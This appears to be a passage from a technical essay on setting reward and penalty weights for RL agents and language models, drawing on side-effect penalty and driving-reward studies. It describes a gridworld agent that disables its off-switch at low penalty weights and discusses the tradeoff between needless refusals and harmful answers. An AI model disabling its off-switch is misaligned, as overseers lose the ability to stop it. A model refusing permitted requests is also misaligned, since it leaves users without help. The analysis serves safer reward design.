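In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalized an agent's actions in small grid puzzles based on how much each action changed its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. They tested a range of values for λ, the coefficient that multiplies this penalty. In one puzzle, the agent has to reach a goal without getting a crate stuck in a corner.

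When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the other goals. This made the scaled penalty exactly 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. When λ was small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. At values in between, it reached the goal safely. Turner and colleagues concluded that a developer could "seemingly" lower λ until the agent became effective.

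In another of the puzzles, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and forgo the goal. A version of the agent that learned by trial and error left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Lowering λ therefore took it from doing nothing to disabling the switch, with no safe and useful setting in between. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone at λ = 0.67, because its penalty included the delayed effects of disabling it. Measuring the side effect better fixed the problem, which lowering λ more slowly would not have done.

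These are toy problems, but they support both the advice and the warning. For language models, relaxing a penalty by continuing to train the same model may also not be reversible. In the level-of-detail example, going back one step would not have restored the refusals, so it is safer to start each run from the original model.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticizes the original side-effect penalty because it gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur. The paper proposes adjusting λ during use to keep the long-run rate of these outcomes at a target. This avoids guessing λ, but the system has to detect undesirable outcomes to learn from them. Because the target applies to an average, a system could also meet it by mixing full answers with refusals.

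### Reading a weight as an exchange rate

Reward weights determine how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, one unit of safety is worth (1 − w)/w units of helpfulness. Suppose a needless refusal reduces helpfulness by one unit and a harmful answer reduces safety by one unit. One harmful answer is as bad as nine needless refusals at w = 0.1, and as bad as 99 at w = 0.01. People can debate these ratios more easily than whether w should be 0.1 or 0.01.

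Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this idea to check published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared staying parked, reaching the destination, and crashing halfway there, then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked.

Suppose a 10-kilometer trip earns 1 point per kilometer, a crash loses 100 points and staying parked earns 0. A successful trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, so 9.5 successful trips make up for one crash. The car drives 95 kilometers on those trips and another 5 before the crash, or 100 kilometers per crash. Even though the penalty is 100 times the reward for a kilometer, driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 kilometers. A developer who wanted at most one crash per million kilometers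 would need a penalty of a million points.

Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One came from a racing video game, which they say shouldn't be held to real-world standards. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the original papers used in training and which can move a threshold a long way, as in Deep Sea Treasure.

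One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it would teach an untrained driving policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Raising the penalty is the reverse of starting with a large one and relaxing it. It suits a simulated car, which can crash without harm while it learns, but starting large is safer for a deployed system, where even one bad action may be unacceptable. A model that has settled on giving full answers under a small penalty may also be hard to make more cautious later.

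An exchange rate has to be calculated between each option and the next best one. In one of TurnTrout's examples, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route pays $11.25 an hour, but someone who would otherwise mow the lawn earns only $25 more for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. Anyone who values an hour at $10 is better off mowing the lawn. Similarly, comparing the full answer with a refusal puts the threshold at w = 0.5, but when the better partial answer is available, the full answer doesn't become the best option until w passes 0.6.

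If the exchange rate and the scores are right, a flip isn't a mistake, because the two behaviors are almost equally good at the threshold. If a developer dislikes both extremes there and would prefer a lower-scoring partial answer, the scores don't reflect what matters. Tuning the weight more finely won't fix that. The developer needs different scores, or a rule that can favor the partial answer, such as a minimum for each response or a product of rewards.

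Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in the same unit, such as money, which removes the need for separate weights. Some prices already exist for driving. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a measure of what small reductions in the risk of death are worth, at $11.6 million in 2020. The harm from a borderline answer is much harder to price because it depends on what the user does next.

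### Checking the spread of responses

Sampling each prompt repeatedly can show whether the model's behavior on that prompt has flipped or is mixed, and it requires no extra training. With 500 prompts and 20 samples each, a developer has to generate and label 10,000 responses per model. There is a fairly strong case for doing this, because fine-tuning experiments have found abrupt changes on individual questions that were not visible in the average.

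Enough samples can also give early warning of a flip. A developer needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs 1% of the time. With only 20, the developer would miss it about 80% of the time.

Under a KL penalty, the developer may be able to forecast a threshold without crossing it, because the log-odds of one fixed response against another change linearly with w. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, the share of full answers is 11.9% at w = 0.40 (log-odds of −2.0) and 23.1% at w = 0.44 (log-odds of −1.2). At that rate, the log-odds reach zero, an even split, at w = 0.50.

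At β = 0.01, full answers would be too rare at both weights to appear in samples. But a developer can calculate the exact probability a model assigns to any fixed text, and the forecast from those probabilities would still be 0.50. This method follows from the formula for the best policy but has not been tested. It would fail if training stopped early or if normalization changed the effective weights.

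### Keeping a margin

A weight should be far enough from the threshold to allow for errors in the scale of the rewards. In the two-answer example, a 10% error in the scale of one reward moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.48 or 0.52, and a doubling moves it to 0.33 or 0.67. With a KL penalty, the weight also has to be far enough from the threshold to make the unwanted answer rare. Keeping that answer below 1% requires a distance of about 2.3β, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 0.023 at β = 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore allows a smaller margin, but the unwanted answer can become common with less warning if the threshold moves.

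Getting a margin means giving up some desired behavior. If the thresholds of different prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.4 turns a tenth of all requests from full answers into refusals. Some prompts will also be close to their thresholds whatever weight the developer picks, so a margin makes more sense for a specific group of prompts, such as dangerous chemistry questions, than for the whole test set.

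The best direct evidence that small margins matter comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments, where a few percentage points separated recovery from collapse. But no experiment described here tested a rule for how large a margin should be.

### Re-testing after a change

A weight is only meaningful together with the reward scales, the reference policy and the model it was chosen for. Turner and colleagues prove that if a developer multiplies the main reward by some number, they must multiply their penalty's weight, λ, by the same number to keep the same behavior.

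A new reference policy can also move the threshold, especially when β is large. A new model can too, since thresholds for learning rare facts fell as models grew, and a more capable model may write a better partial answer that scores highest at weights where no intermediate answer did before. A longer training run is also a reason to retest, because some weights only delay a collapse.

A full re-test might use nine runs, three at the chosen weight and three at a weight on either side. After a change in reward scale, a first step that needs no training is to score stored responses with the new rewards and recalculate each prompt's threshold. This would catch a rescaled reward but miss changes in what the model can do or in how training proceeds. There is good evidence that thresholds move, but whether three weights are enough to detect the movement depends on how steep the change is and how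 far apart the weights are.

### What developers disclose

Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process wrote down a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. They got the missing details for the other nine from the authors. This is a small sample from one field, published by 2021, so it doesn't show how language-model developers set weights today.

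Their main objection to trial and error is that it fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers usually train longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it. But they accept changing a reward when the designer learns something new about the goal from a system's behavior. By that standard, a developer who sees a flip can reasonably revise the exchange rate after deciding it was wrong, but shouldn't keep adjusting the weight just because one training run looked better.

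Some language-model papers, such as O-Researcher, publish their reward weights. To judge how close those weights are to a flip, a reader would also need the reward scales, the normalization method, the KL coefficient and the results at neighboring weights.
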